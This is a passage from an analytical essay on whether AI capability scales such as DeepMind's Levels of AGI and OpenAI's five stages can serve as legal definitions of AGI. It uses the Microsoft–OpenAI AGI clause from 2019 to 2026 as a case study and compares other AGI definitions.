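# Can a Scale of AI Capability Levels Serve as a Legal or Contractual Definition of Artificial General Intelligence?

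## Capability scales and what the law needs from a definition

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive work. The phrase goes back to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. Its exact meaning is still disputed, including which people the system must match, at which tasks, and with how much help. Researchers could leave these questions open while nothing depended on the answers, but somebody has to answer them once a contract or law depends on whether a system is AGI.

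The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter was still on OpenAI's website in mid-2026. By then, the company's chief executive had restated its principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which keeps AGI in the company's mission but does not define it.

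In the charter's wording, "most" work could mean most occupations, most tasks or most of the value that workers produce. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that the wording also leaves open which occupations count, how good the work must be, how much supervision the system may have, and how much the work may cost and how long it may take. The charter also sets a single threshold, so it offers no way to describe a system that has only partly reached it. A capability scale does, because it is an ordered set of levels that describes how able and how general an AI system is.

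### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

In the Google DeepMind paper *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not its internal processes, so it should not require consciousness. It should consider both the range of tasks a system can do and how well it does them. It should require cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, and treat physical ability as a bonus. A system should qualify if it has been shown to be able to do the work, even if nobody deploys it. The test tasks should be ones that people value in real life. Finally, a definition should mark stages of progress instead of a single endpoint.

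The resulting scale has two dimensions, performance and generality. The table follows the paper's September 2025 revision, which still includes the authors' approximate placements of systems from 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems (one clearly scoped task or set of tasks) | General systems (a wide range of non-physical tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Human-in-the-loop computing, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
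| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based systems | "Emerging AGI": ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | "Competent AGI": none |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | "Expert AGI": none |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | "Exceptional AGI": none |
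| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | "Artificial superintelligence": none |

A percentile depends on the population with which the system is compared. For levels 2 to 4, that population is adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system is rated at a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, and it may do better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but did most other tasks at the Emerging level, so they rated the models Emerging overall.

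Generality, unlike performance, has only two values, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality.

Autonomy has a separate scale, which describes how people and the system divide the work.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Capability likely to make it workable |
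|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | None |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates routine parts of it | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals and coordinate goals and tasks | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and a person guides it or does sub-tasks | Expert AGI |
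| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

Greater capability makes higher autonomy levels possible, but designers and users choose which level to use. An owner could keep an Exceptional AGI at autonomy level 1, as a tool, and it would still be an Exceptional AGI on the scale. Unlike the scale, OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", and it is debatable whether this system would qualify.

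The authors wanted "a common language" for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. They modelled their scale on the levels of driving automation that engineers and officials use to talk about self-driving cars, and hoped that shared definitions would help policymakers and regulators set clear criteria. But they proposed no benchmark, because they said building one is immensely complex and needs people from many organisations and disciplines. Burnell's paper, which has Morris and Legg among its authors, calls the 2023 scale a "first step", and its abstract says there is still no clear framework for measuring progress towards AGI.

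### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI showed its staff its own five-level scale on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the wording from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced. Level 1, "chatbots", is AI with conversational language. Level 2, "reasoners", is human-level problem-solving. Level 3, "agents", is systems that can take actions. Level 4, "innovators", is AI that can aid in invention. Level 5, "organizations", is AI that can do the work of an organization.

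Other accounts of the Bloomberg report give more detail on the levels. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) describes a reasoner as solving basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. An agent can spend several days acting on a user's behalf, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI's leaders told staff at the time that the company was at level 1 and close to level 2.

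The stages measure different things. The first concerns how people interact with the system, the second how hard a problem it can solve, the third whether it acts, and the last two what it produces. A system might therefore qualify as an agent but not as a reasoner, and the published wording does not specify which level it would then have. As Goldman noticed, the list does not mention AGI, so a reader cannot tell whether AGI arrives at level 4, at level 5 or later.

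In a post of 23 July 2024, which the 311 Institute quotes, OpenAI wrote that the levels were unfinished and were meant to help it and its stakeholders "categorize and track AI progress". Quartz reported that OpenAI's leaders could change the levels after hearing from employees, investors and the board.

### Descriptions and operative definitions

Both scales are descriptive. If one engineer rates a system Emerging and another rates it Competent, they learn something about how the other sees the system and can carry on working. An operative definition is one on which rights or duties depend. If the parties to a contract disagree about whether a system meets such a definition, someone has to decide whether it does, and one party may lose a licence or a payment as a result.

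A trigger is an event that starts or ends a right or duty. As a small example, OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The charter suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical triggering condition. Much more money was at stake in the clause of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft that would end Microsoft's rights once AGI was reached. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* likened that clause to a partnership that dissolves on an event nobody can identify.

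A threshold matters even before anyone invokes it. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that a threshold changes both organisations' incentives even when the technology stays the same. Each side has a reason to argue for the reading that suits it, and will look for loose wording that a researcher would pass over.

Aguilera Briones distinguishes definitions by their function. People who want a definition for coordination need only a shared vocabulary and can tolerate vagueness, while those who want early warning of danger can tolerate false alarms. A definition used for adjudication must avoid both, because independent and competent evaluators must be able to reach a verdict on a given system, and parties with a stake in that verdict must not be able to manipulate it. A definition can therefore be good for research but bad for a contract, even if it contains no mistakes.

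### What a legal definition has to do

Lawyers have written more about defining AI than about defining AGI, but much of that work also applies to AGI. The law review article *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025) remarks that few of the nations and international bodies trying to regulate AI can define it. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) asked what any legal definition must achieve. Schuett derived six requirements from EU and US law, and these reduce to four: a definition should cover the right cases, be precise enough to apply, be checkable by those who apply it, and remain usable over time.

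A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that the law's purpose gives no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that it should cover. Over-inclusion violates the EU principle of proportionality, while under-inclusion makes a law ineffective. For example, a statute that defined AI as systems that achieve goals in the world would cover a program that plays board games, which needs no regulation. It would also miss a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because that car fails at its goal. Whether a definition covers the right cases therefore depends on the purpose of the law or contract.

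A legal definition is precise if one can tell clearly whether a case falls under it. Both the EU principle of legal certainty and the US vagueness doctrine require this precision. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process if people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how an imprecise definition can lead companies to overcomply out of caution, or to undercomply by accident and then face punishment.

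An obvious reply is that courts handle imprecise words every day. Schuett has two answers to it. Vagueness comes in degrees, and "AI" lies near the far end. And if a legislature leaves the word to the courts, the courts must then work out a definition that meets the same requirements, so the problem has only changed hands. (Schuett does allow that lawyers from common-law countries, who are used to definitions made by judges, may find this less troubling.)

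A precise definition is of little use if nobody can check it. Schuett asks that people without expert knowledge be able to apply a definition, at least in principle, and that doing so take little effort and rely on information they would normally have. The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their written answers, does not meet this standard because a court cannot stage one every time it has to decide whether a system counts as AI.

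This demand makes proxies attractive. A proxy is a quantity that stands in for capability and is easier to establish, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model. Developers can estimate that amount before training begins and verify it afterwards. Capability is much harder to measure, and generally nobody can measure it until the model exists.

Proxies tend to fail the last requirement, durability. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers and defined them by how many millions of theoretical operations they could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon reached that threshold. The Clinton administration raised it repeatedly, and eventually the unit of measurement became obsolete. As a result, *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* says, the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years. A definition that refers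 directly to capability is less exposed to this problem because it does not depend on a fixed relation between hardware performance and capability.

These requirements bind legislators. Two companies may sign a contract whose key term would be too broad or too vague for a statute, and proportionality does not prevent this. But they still need a term that a judge or arbitrator can apply, and in a long-running contract that term must remain usable as the technology changes.

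AGI differs from other AI in the generality of its intelligence, and Schuett doubted that anyone could define that capability precisely enough for law. Schuett proposed instead defining narrower capabilities that might lead to AGI, such as a system's ability to improve its own performance repeatedly. Such definitions may help a regulator who worries about risk, but they are less useful to parties who have already written "AGI" into a contract.

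### Rules and standards

Drafters can also choose when to supply the precision. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, because the legislature settles its content before anyone drives. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides what the duty required only afterwards. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more for people to interpret when deciding how to act and for an adjudicator to apply later. People are also more likely to comply with a rule if they can work out more cheaply in advance what it requires.

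In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) distinguishes how much detail a law contains from when that detail is decided. A standard can become very detailed once courts have decided enough cases under it. An AGI trigger in a contract is unlikely to develop this way, because it fires at most once and there would be no later cases to add detail. On drafting costs alone, this favours a standard, since the parties could otherwise spend years agreeing on a list of tasks for a clause that is applied a single time. But under a standard, they must plan and invest for years without knowing what the decision will be.

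It also matters who interprets a standard. Under regulation by principles, according to *From Principles to Rules* (2024), the regulated companies interpret the requirement themselves when they decide how to comply. The developer, which knows the most about the system and often has the most to gain, would be the first to interpret a loosely worded AGI threshold.

### Which of these demands does a descriptive scale meet as written?

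OpenAI's five stages provide very little of what the law needs from a definition. They have no list of tasks, no pass mark, and no comparison population apart from the reported comparison with a person who has a doctorate. The company can also rewrite them at any time. Axios suspected in 2024 that AI companies might only be replacing one set of vague terms with another, and the phrase "human-level problem-solving" supports that suspicion because it is about as hard to define as AGI.

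Levels of AGI does better, especially on coverage. Because it treats generality as a separate dimension, a highly capable but narrow system such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, cannot trigger an AGI clause by accident. Its position on autonomy is also explicit. Aguilera Briones scored several definitions on their fitness for adjudication and gave DeepMind's scale the top mark for generality and for clarity about autonomy. The scale got a middling mark on whether one can turn it into an agreed test, how exactly it specifies the comparison population, and how stable it is over time. The charter's wording got the middling mark on all five criteria. These are one author's judgements, and no second rater has tested them, but the text of the DeepMind paper supports them.

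The percentiles make the scale look more precise than it is. Morris and colleagues say they have not settled which tasks make up generality, what share of them a system must master, or whether some are compulsory. Their wording for the share varies between reaching the level on "most" tasks, passing "the majority" of a future benchmark, and passing what they expect to be "a very high percentage". A system that passed 60% of the tasks would meet the first two standards but not the third.

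A judge also could not check the result, because there is no test battery, meaning a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules. The authors argue against a wholly fixed one and want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, since nobody can list everything a general system might do. That makes sense for research, but in a contract it would let the threshold move after the parties sign.

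The scale's human percentiles should age more slowly than a count of operations per second, but its labels and comparison population are less settled. Level 4 has already changed its name, and Burnell and colleagues now propose to compare AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, rather than adults skilled at each task. Parties could deal with revisions by naming a dated version of the paper. Whoever applied that version would still have to choose the tasks and the pass mark, as a court does with a standard, even though "at least the 50th percentile" looks like a rule such as a speed limit.

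## The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest a second billion. In return it received exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, according to court filings that GeekWire reviewed. The licence covered only technology that came before AGI, so the companies needed a way to tell when AGI had arrived. They added a second test in 2023, brought in a panel of experts in 2025, and in April 2026 replaced most of the terms that depended on AGI with dates.

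The 2019 contract is public, but the 2023 terms are known mainly from press reports, some of which rely on anonymous sources. The main sources for 2025 and 2026 are the companies' own announcements, which summarise the agreements without reproducing them.

### The 2019 contract

The contract became public in May 2026 as an exhibit in Musk v. Altman (Lopatto and Field, 2026). Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning its non-profit mission. Microsoft was also a defendant. The 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in The Verge, *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, 2026).

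This definition has the same gaps as the one in OpenAI's charter, which differs only in saying "systems" where the contract says "a system". Even that difference could matter. Suppose OpenAI had one model that wrote software, another that kept accounts and a third that answered customers, and that together they covered most economically valuable work. The charter's definition would arguably include the three models together, but the contract's wording suggests that one system must do all the work. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that a product that sends each job to the right model is itself one system.

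In its July 2019 announcement of the partnership, OpenAI described AGI differently from the contract. It wrote that an AGI would be "capable of mastering a field of study to the world-expert level", and would master more fields than any one person. That is a test of expertise, while the contract's test concerns paid work and autonomy. A system with a world expert's command of physics, law and medicine would pass the test of expertise but could fail the contract's test if it needed constant supervision or could not do the ordinary jobs that make up most of the economy. The contract's wording would normally prevail over a press announcement. But if a court found that wording ambiguous and admitted outside evidence, either side could cite the announcement to show what OpenAI had meant.

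The Verge's report gives the definition but no procedure for applying it. The clearest public account of who decided comes from OpenAI's own website, which VentureBeat quoted in November 2023. The six directors of OpenAI's non-profit would determine when the company had attained AGI. The resulting system would then be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", because those terms applied only to pre-AGI technology. (IP is intellectual property, which here includes the models and the methods for making them.)

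On this wording, Microsoft would have kept its licence to earlier models and lost any claim to the AGI system. GeekWire likewise describes the clause as cutting Microsoft off from future models. The software developer Simon Willison, who collected the public statements about the clause, summarises it more broadly, as making Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology "null and void" (*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, 2026). OpenAI's own text supports the narrower reading.

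OpenAI had insisted on the condition, according to Reuters. The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about it in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. That may explain why Microsoft accepted such a loose definition when investing a billion dollars, and let OpenAI's board decide whether it had been met. Microsoft's access otherwise ran through 2030, and The Information described a finding by the board that OpenAI had achieved AGI as the only risk to that access.

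OpenAI's board, which had the power to end Microsoft's access to new models, changed within a week in November 2023, and Microsoft had some influence over who joined it. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as a director. Four days later OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Microsoft had no seat on either board, and nobody had consulted it about the dismissal. But text messages in the court filings show that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, suggested candidates for the new board and objected to at least one. GeekWire calls this "a shadow veto", though the messages it describes do not concern the AGI clause.

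Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced no ruling on what the definition meant. The jury found for OpenAI on 18 May 2026 because Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

### The profit test of 2023

Microsoft agreed in March 2021 to invest up to $2 billion more, and in January 2023 a further $10 billion. The 2023 agreement added a second concept, "sufficient AGI". The Information described its terms in December 2024, in a passage that Willison reproduces. According to documents OpenAI had distributed to investors, AGI would be achieved "only when" OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

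The $100 billion figure comes from the way OpenAI raised money and seems to have little to do with intelligence. In 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company beneath its non-profit. Investors could earn returns up to a cap, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit's mission. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote to colleagues in July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and so hardly constraining. The $100 billion was the total that the earliest investors could receive under their caps. A system that met the test could therefore earn enough to pay those investors their maximum returns.

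This gives the clause a commercial logic that the charter's definition lacks. Microsoft would not lose access to OpenAI's new technology until OpenAI had something valuable enough to pay Microsoft off. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined a version of this in which OpenAI's board builds a superintelligence, sends the investors a cheque for their capped return and parts ways with them.

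Microsoft's own target was of a similar size. Its planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on its OpenAI investments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by then. This internal target does not show how the two companies settled on a threshold for AGI.

The test is based on what the systems are able to earn, so OpenAI would not have needed to collect the money first, but someone would have had to forecast the profits. A forecast depends on the period it covers, the prices OpenAI could charge, the cost of running the systems and the strength of competitors. A new rival could therefore lower the forecast without any change in what OpenAI's systems could do.

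WIRED published two conflicting accounts in 2025 of how the profit test fitted with the board's power to declare AGI. In *OpenAI's Unreleased AGI Paper Could Complicate Microsoft Negotiations*, a source described two separate definitions. The board could decide on its own that OpenAI had reached AGI as the charter defines it, which would immediately cut Microsoft off from the AGI technology. If OpenAI instead claimed to have reached "sufficient AGI", Microsoft had to approve the finding. In *Microsoft and OpenAI's AGI Fight Is Bigger Than a Contract*, Steven Levy wrote that OpenAI had to meet both the charter definition and the profit test before it could withhold anything. Microsoft could challenge the board's finding on the charter definition only by suing. The finding on profit required Microsoft's agreement, which it could not unreasonably refuse.

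Suppose that in 2025 the board had declared an excellent coding system to be AGI, but nobody believed the system could earn $100 billion. Microsoft would have lost its rights to that system at once on the first account, but kept them on Levy's.

The published contract cannot settle the matter, because it dates from 2019 and the companies added the profit test four years later. The remaining evidence is mixed. GeekWire's history of the partnership, which drew on more than 200 documents, describes a board declaration as enough to cut Microsoft off under the earlier terms. OpenAI's website also mentioned only the board, ten months after the January 2023 investment. However, The Information's phrase "only when" makes the profit test a necessary condition. A short description of the clause might easily leave out a second condition, but it is harder to explain why OpenAI would tell investors that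 AGI required a certain earning power if its board could waive that requirement. The evidence therefore leans towards Levy's account, but only the text of the 2023 agreement could confirm it.

### OpenAI's unpublished capability scale

While these terms were in force, OpenAI staff were writing a paper called "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities". WIRED obtained a draft dated September 2024, two months after OpenAI had shown its staff five stages that run from chatbots to organizations. The draft's levels described performance more directly than those stages did. At level 1, an AI uses language fluently and does a wide range of tasks at least as well as a beginner. At level 2, it does more sophisticated tasks on request, including some that would take a trained expert an hour. The draft placed OpenAI's models of the time near the bottom of the scale.

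The draft deliberately offered no single definition of AGI. It treated the term as too vague and too binary, and instead described a spectrum of increasingly general and powerful systems. It gave no dates for reaching the levels, but discussed how each might affect education, jobs, science and politics. Google DeepMind's researchers had also argued for stages instead of a single endpoint, but OpenAI had signed a contract that depended on such an endpoint.

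WIRED's sources thought the paper could make it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI, because it contained specific claims about what future systems would be able to do. Their view did not depend on the scale having legal force. Under the charter's wording, OpenAI's board could call a system AGI without placing it on any scale. But once the company had published five levels and put its current models near the bottom, Microsoft could ask which level the new system had reached, what had changed since the paper, and why that level was enough, and a judge would probably ask the same questions. Leaving AGI undefined would have given OpenAI only partial protection, since anyone could compare the declared system with the descriptions of levels 3, 4 and 5.

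By late 2024 the paper seemed close to publication, and OpenAI had brought in a copy editor. Two sources told WIRED that the Microsoft partnership was one reason it was held back. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson called the five levels an early attempt at classifying stages and terminology, and said the document was not a scientific research paper.

WIRED had a copy of the draft, so its existence and contents are well supported. Anonymous sources and OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer, disagree about why it was not published, and the draft itself cannot show which account is right. OpenAI's explanation is plausible on its face, since companies abandon many drafts. But some people close to the work evidently believed that a purely descriptive scale could affect the company's contractual position. Although the contract did not refer to the scale, publishing it might have given Microsoft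 evidence to use against a declaration of AGI.

### The October 2025 terms

The companies reopened the clause when OpenAI planned to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on the change, and under the 2019 agreement OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to make it. GeekWire reports that the two companies signed a memorandum of understanding on 11 September 2025, and they completed the deal on 28 October. Microsoft then held roughly 27% of the new corporation, a stake worth about $135 billion.

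OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI that OpenAI made. OpenAI would therefore have to declare AGI before the panel could act, although GeekWire describes the panel as making the declaration itself. The announcement gives neither Microsoft nor the panel a way to start the process, so if OpenAI had chosen not to declare that a system was AGI, the panel would have had no declaration to verify, even if everyone else regarded the system as AGI.

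The new terms also changed how much depended on the answer.

| Right or duty | When it would end under the October 2025 terms |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products, including models made after AGI | After 2032, whether or not AGI had arrived |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or after 2030, whichever came first |
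| Exclusivity of Microsoft's IP rights, and of its Azure cloud for access to OpenAI's models through an API (a connection for other companies' software) | On AGI |
| OpenAI's payment of a share of its revenue to Microsoft | When the panel verified AGI |
| Limits on the computing power Microsoft could use if it built AGI with OpenAI's IP | When AGI was declared |

Microsoft's greatest risk under the earlier terms had been losing access to future models. It now had rights to models through 2032, including rights to post-AGI models subject to "appropriate safety guardrails". A finding of AGI could still end its access to research methods, but at most about five years early. Microsoft would still keep its rights to the models' architecture, their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the code for running and adjusting them.

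However, research IP also included models that OpenAI intended only for internal use or for research. This category could have mattered, because a developer may keep its strongest system in-house for some time. If OpenAI had first reached AGI with such a model, the panel's verification might have ended Microsoft's rights to that model. OpenAI's summary does not explain how this would fit with Microsoft's right to post-AGI models, or when an internal model would start to count as a product.

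Under the announced terms, the revenue share had no final date, so OpenAI's obligation would have continued indefinitely if the panel never verified AGI. The companies said OpenAI would make the payments over a longer period but did not publish the schedule.

The summary uses three expressions for the event that changes the parties' rights. Exclusivity lasts "until" AGI, the computing limits apply before AGI is "declared", and the revenue share lasts until the panel "verifies" it. Months might pass between a declaration and its verification, and the panel might reject the declaration. A reader of the announcement cannot tell whether Azure would have remained exclusive in the meantime. The full contract may well have been clearer, but anyone drafting a similar clause would need to choose one event or explain how the events differ.

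The computing limits are the only known case of the companies using a technical proxy. Microsoft had gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but if it used OpenAI's IP to do so before AGI was declared, its models had to stay within certain thresholds of computing power. The companies did not publish the thresholds but described them as much larger than the computing power behind the leading models of the day. They could agree on a measurable quantity for this purpose, but experts still had to judge whether AGI itself had arrived.

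The companies did not announce who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members, what evidence OpenAI would have to provide, how long the panel could take or whether anyone could appeal. They also did not announce whether the panel would apply the 2019 wording, the profit test, both, or a new definition. *Vow Renewal in Silicon Valley?*, a comment from the intellectual property blog IPKat, objected that the length of the licence now depended on a technological event that a private mechanism would determine "with no public accountability". Private decision-making is common in commercial contracts, often because companies want confidentiality. But a finding that AGI existed would have interested many people outside the two companies, and under these terms they might not have learned the reasons for it.

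### Dates instead of a definition

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, and it issued a joint statement with Microsoft the same day. In the version on its site, Microsoft stated that nothing in the announcements changed the terms the companies had shared in October, and that it kept its exclusive licence. Willison quotes a further passage, "AGI definition and processes are unchanged", which means that both the contractual definition and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had met it remained the same.

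The statement confirms that the contract still defined AGI in February 2026. It does not reveal the definition, because the October announcement it refers to did not include one. The 2019 wording that emerged at the trial in May may still have been in force, or the companies may have replaced it in 2023 or 2025.

Two months later, on 27 April, they amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published the same list of terms. OpenAI would continue to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage as before but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI could offer all its products on any cloud, but they would normally appear first on Azure. Microsoft would stop paying a share of its own revenue to OpenAI.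 Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue and that the companies removed the provision that would have ended these payments once AGI was reached.

The April terms tied the end of the revenue share to a date instead of the verification of AGI. If a panel had verified AGI in 2028, OpenAI could have stopped accruing payments under the October terms, but the April terms require it to pay through 2030 unless it reaches the cap. In exchange, Microsoft gave up the payments it would have received after 2030 if no panel had ever verified AGI. The companies no longer need to agree on whether a system is AGI to work out what OpenAI owes.

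The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was dead, but qualified this with "as far as I can tell". The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* reported without that qualification that the companies had officially dropped it. The published terms support this conclusion for payments and for exclusivity, which ended in April whether or not AGI had arrived. Microsoft's licence to models and products already had a fixed end date.

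The companies said the amendment would simplify their partnership and give both of them flexibility and greater predictability. None of the published documents shows that they gave up on the definition because they found it unworkable. They ended the AGI condition on payments as part of a larger exchange, in which OpenAI gained the freedom to sell through other clouds and Microsoft gained more certain income. Nadella testified in May that in investing, Microsoft had been taking "a massive dependency on OpenAI", and GeekWire reports that he wanted to secure access to the resulting IP. This helps to explain why Microsoft would dislike a clause that threatened its access. But the October terms had already removed most of that threat, so his testimony cannot explain why the companies amended the agreement again six months later.

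The April list omits Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods and the limits on the computing power it may use to build AGI with OpenAI's IP, both of which depended on AGI in the October terms. The list gives an end date only for the licence to "models and products". If the October rule on research methods is still in force, the panel keeps one function until the end of 2030, because it could end Microsoft's access to those methods early by verifying AGI. If the companies removed that rule or gave it a fixed date, the panel may have nothing left to decide. The companies have not published which they did.

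## Choosing the scale and the level that counts as AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI moved most of their terms to fixed dates, but parties who want to tie a right to what a system can do still need a definition of capability. They have to choose a scale and then a level on it. The published scales set very different thresholds for AGI, and some leading definitions depend on something that no set of levels measures. Even careful drafters could therefore use "AGI" to mean systems that arrive years apart.

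### Where each scale places AGI

Google DeepMind's scale uses the word AGI for four of its levels, from "Emerging AGI" to "Exceptional AGI". If a clause defined AGI only by reference to the scale, a party could argue that Emerging AGI is enough, and Google DeepMind had already placed ChatGPT at that level in 2023. However, Google DeepMind associated most earlier ideas of AGI with the next level up, "Competent AGI", at which a system does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the median skilled adult.

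OpenAI's list of five stages omits AGI, but The Decoder, a technology news site, matched the charter's definition to level 5, which is AI that can do the work of an organization. The two standards are only roughly equivalent. A system that did all the work of a small shipping company would arguably be at level 5, but it might be useless at most other economically valuable work. Conversely, a system might outperform people in most occupations but be unable to coordinate the many jobs in a company.

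The charter's wording is also hard to place on DeepMind's scale. "Outperform humans" might mean doing better than the typical worker (roughly level 2, Competent) or better than nearly all workers (level 4, Exceptional). The charter also requires high autonomy, and "Levels of AGI" lists full autonomy as likely to become workable only with Exceptional AGI. One party could argue for level 2 and the other for level 4, each with some support in the charter's wording.

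Even borrowing the name of a level is risky, because different scales can use the same name for different things. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* uses the consultancy's own scale of four stages (competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent) and counts the first as AGI. Forrester's competent AGI works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, whereas DeepMind's Competent AGI must cover most cognitive tasks. If a contract said "competent AGI" without naming the scale, a specialised assistant might satisfy it on Forrester's definition and fall far short on DeepMind's.

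Small differences in wording can matter as much as the choice of scale. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI much as the charter does, but it asks for work "at or above human level", so matching humans is enough, and it emphasises task performance instead of autonomy. It also cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to deploy the machines. Progress since 2023 may have made both dates too late, but the 69-year gap shows how much the choice between these thresholds can change the expected length of a licence.

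Agreeing on a definition would not remove every dispute. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training who look at the same data often disagree about timelines even when they use the same definition. In a contract, though, an agreed definition at least limits the dispute to evidence about the system.

### Definitions that measure something else

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI without a ladder of levels, as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human cognition based on decades of mental testing, and adapts the tests for machines. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points, and a system that scores 100% is AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The models did well where they could rely on knowledge but scored close to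 zero on storing long-term memories.

If a contract defines AGI by a total percentage score, the total can hide a serious gap in a system's abilities. With a threshold of 90%, a system could qualify with perfect scores in nine of the ten abilities and no long-term memory. With a threshold of 100%, a small weakness in one ability would keep the clause from applying, however much paid work the system did. The parties could avoid both results by setting a minimum for each ability, but they would then have to negotiate ten numbers. Aguilera Briones also points out that psychologists have standardised these tests on people, which makes the procedure repeatable but does not establish that an adapted test measures the same ability in a machine.

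AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for, and rejects accumulated performance as the measure. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his ARC-AGI benchmarks, builds on this definition in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The benchmarks consist of unfamiliar puzzles that people find easy. In the latest version, a player explores a small game without instructions and has to work out the goal.

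Critics of this approach say the benchmarks may measure aptitude for only one kind of puzzle. Its defenders answer that the puzzles are diverse and easy for people, so a system that fails them has a real gap in ability. Aguilera Briones finds this answer reasonable but treats the definition's strictness as a choice someone made.

Whether that choice suits a contract depends on the contract's purpose. Suppose a developer trains a system on enormous numbers of examples until it does accounting, legal research and programming better than most professionals. It might still need far more experience than a person to learn a fourth job. The system would earn a great deal of money, so a revenue-sharing clause should probably cover it, but the skill-acquisition definition would exclude it. Learning speed might be the better measure for a clause that restricts dangerous systems, because it indicates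 what a system could soon do as well as what it can already do.

### Had AGI arrived with GPT-6 Astra?

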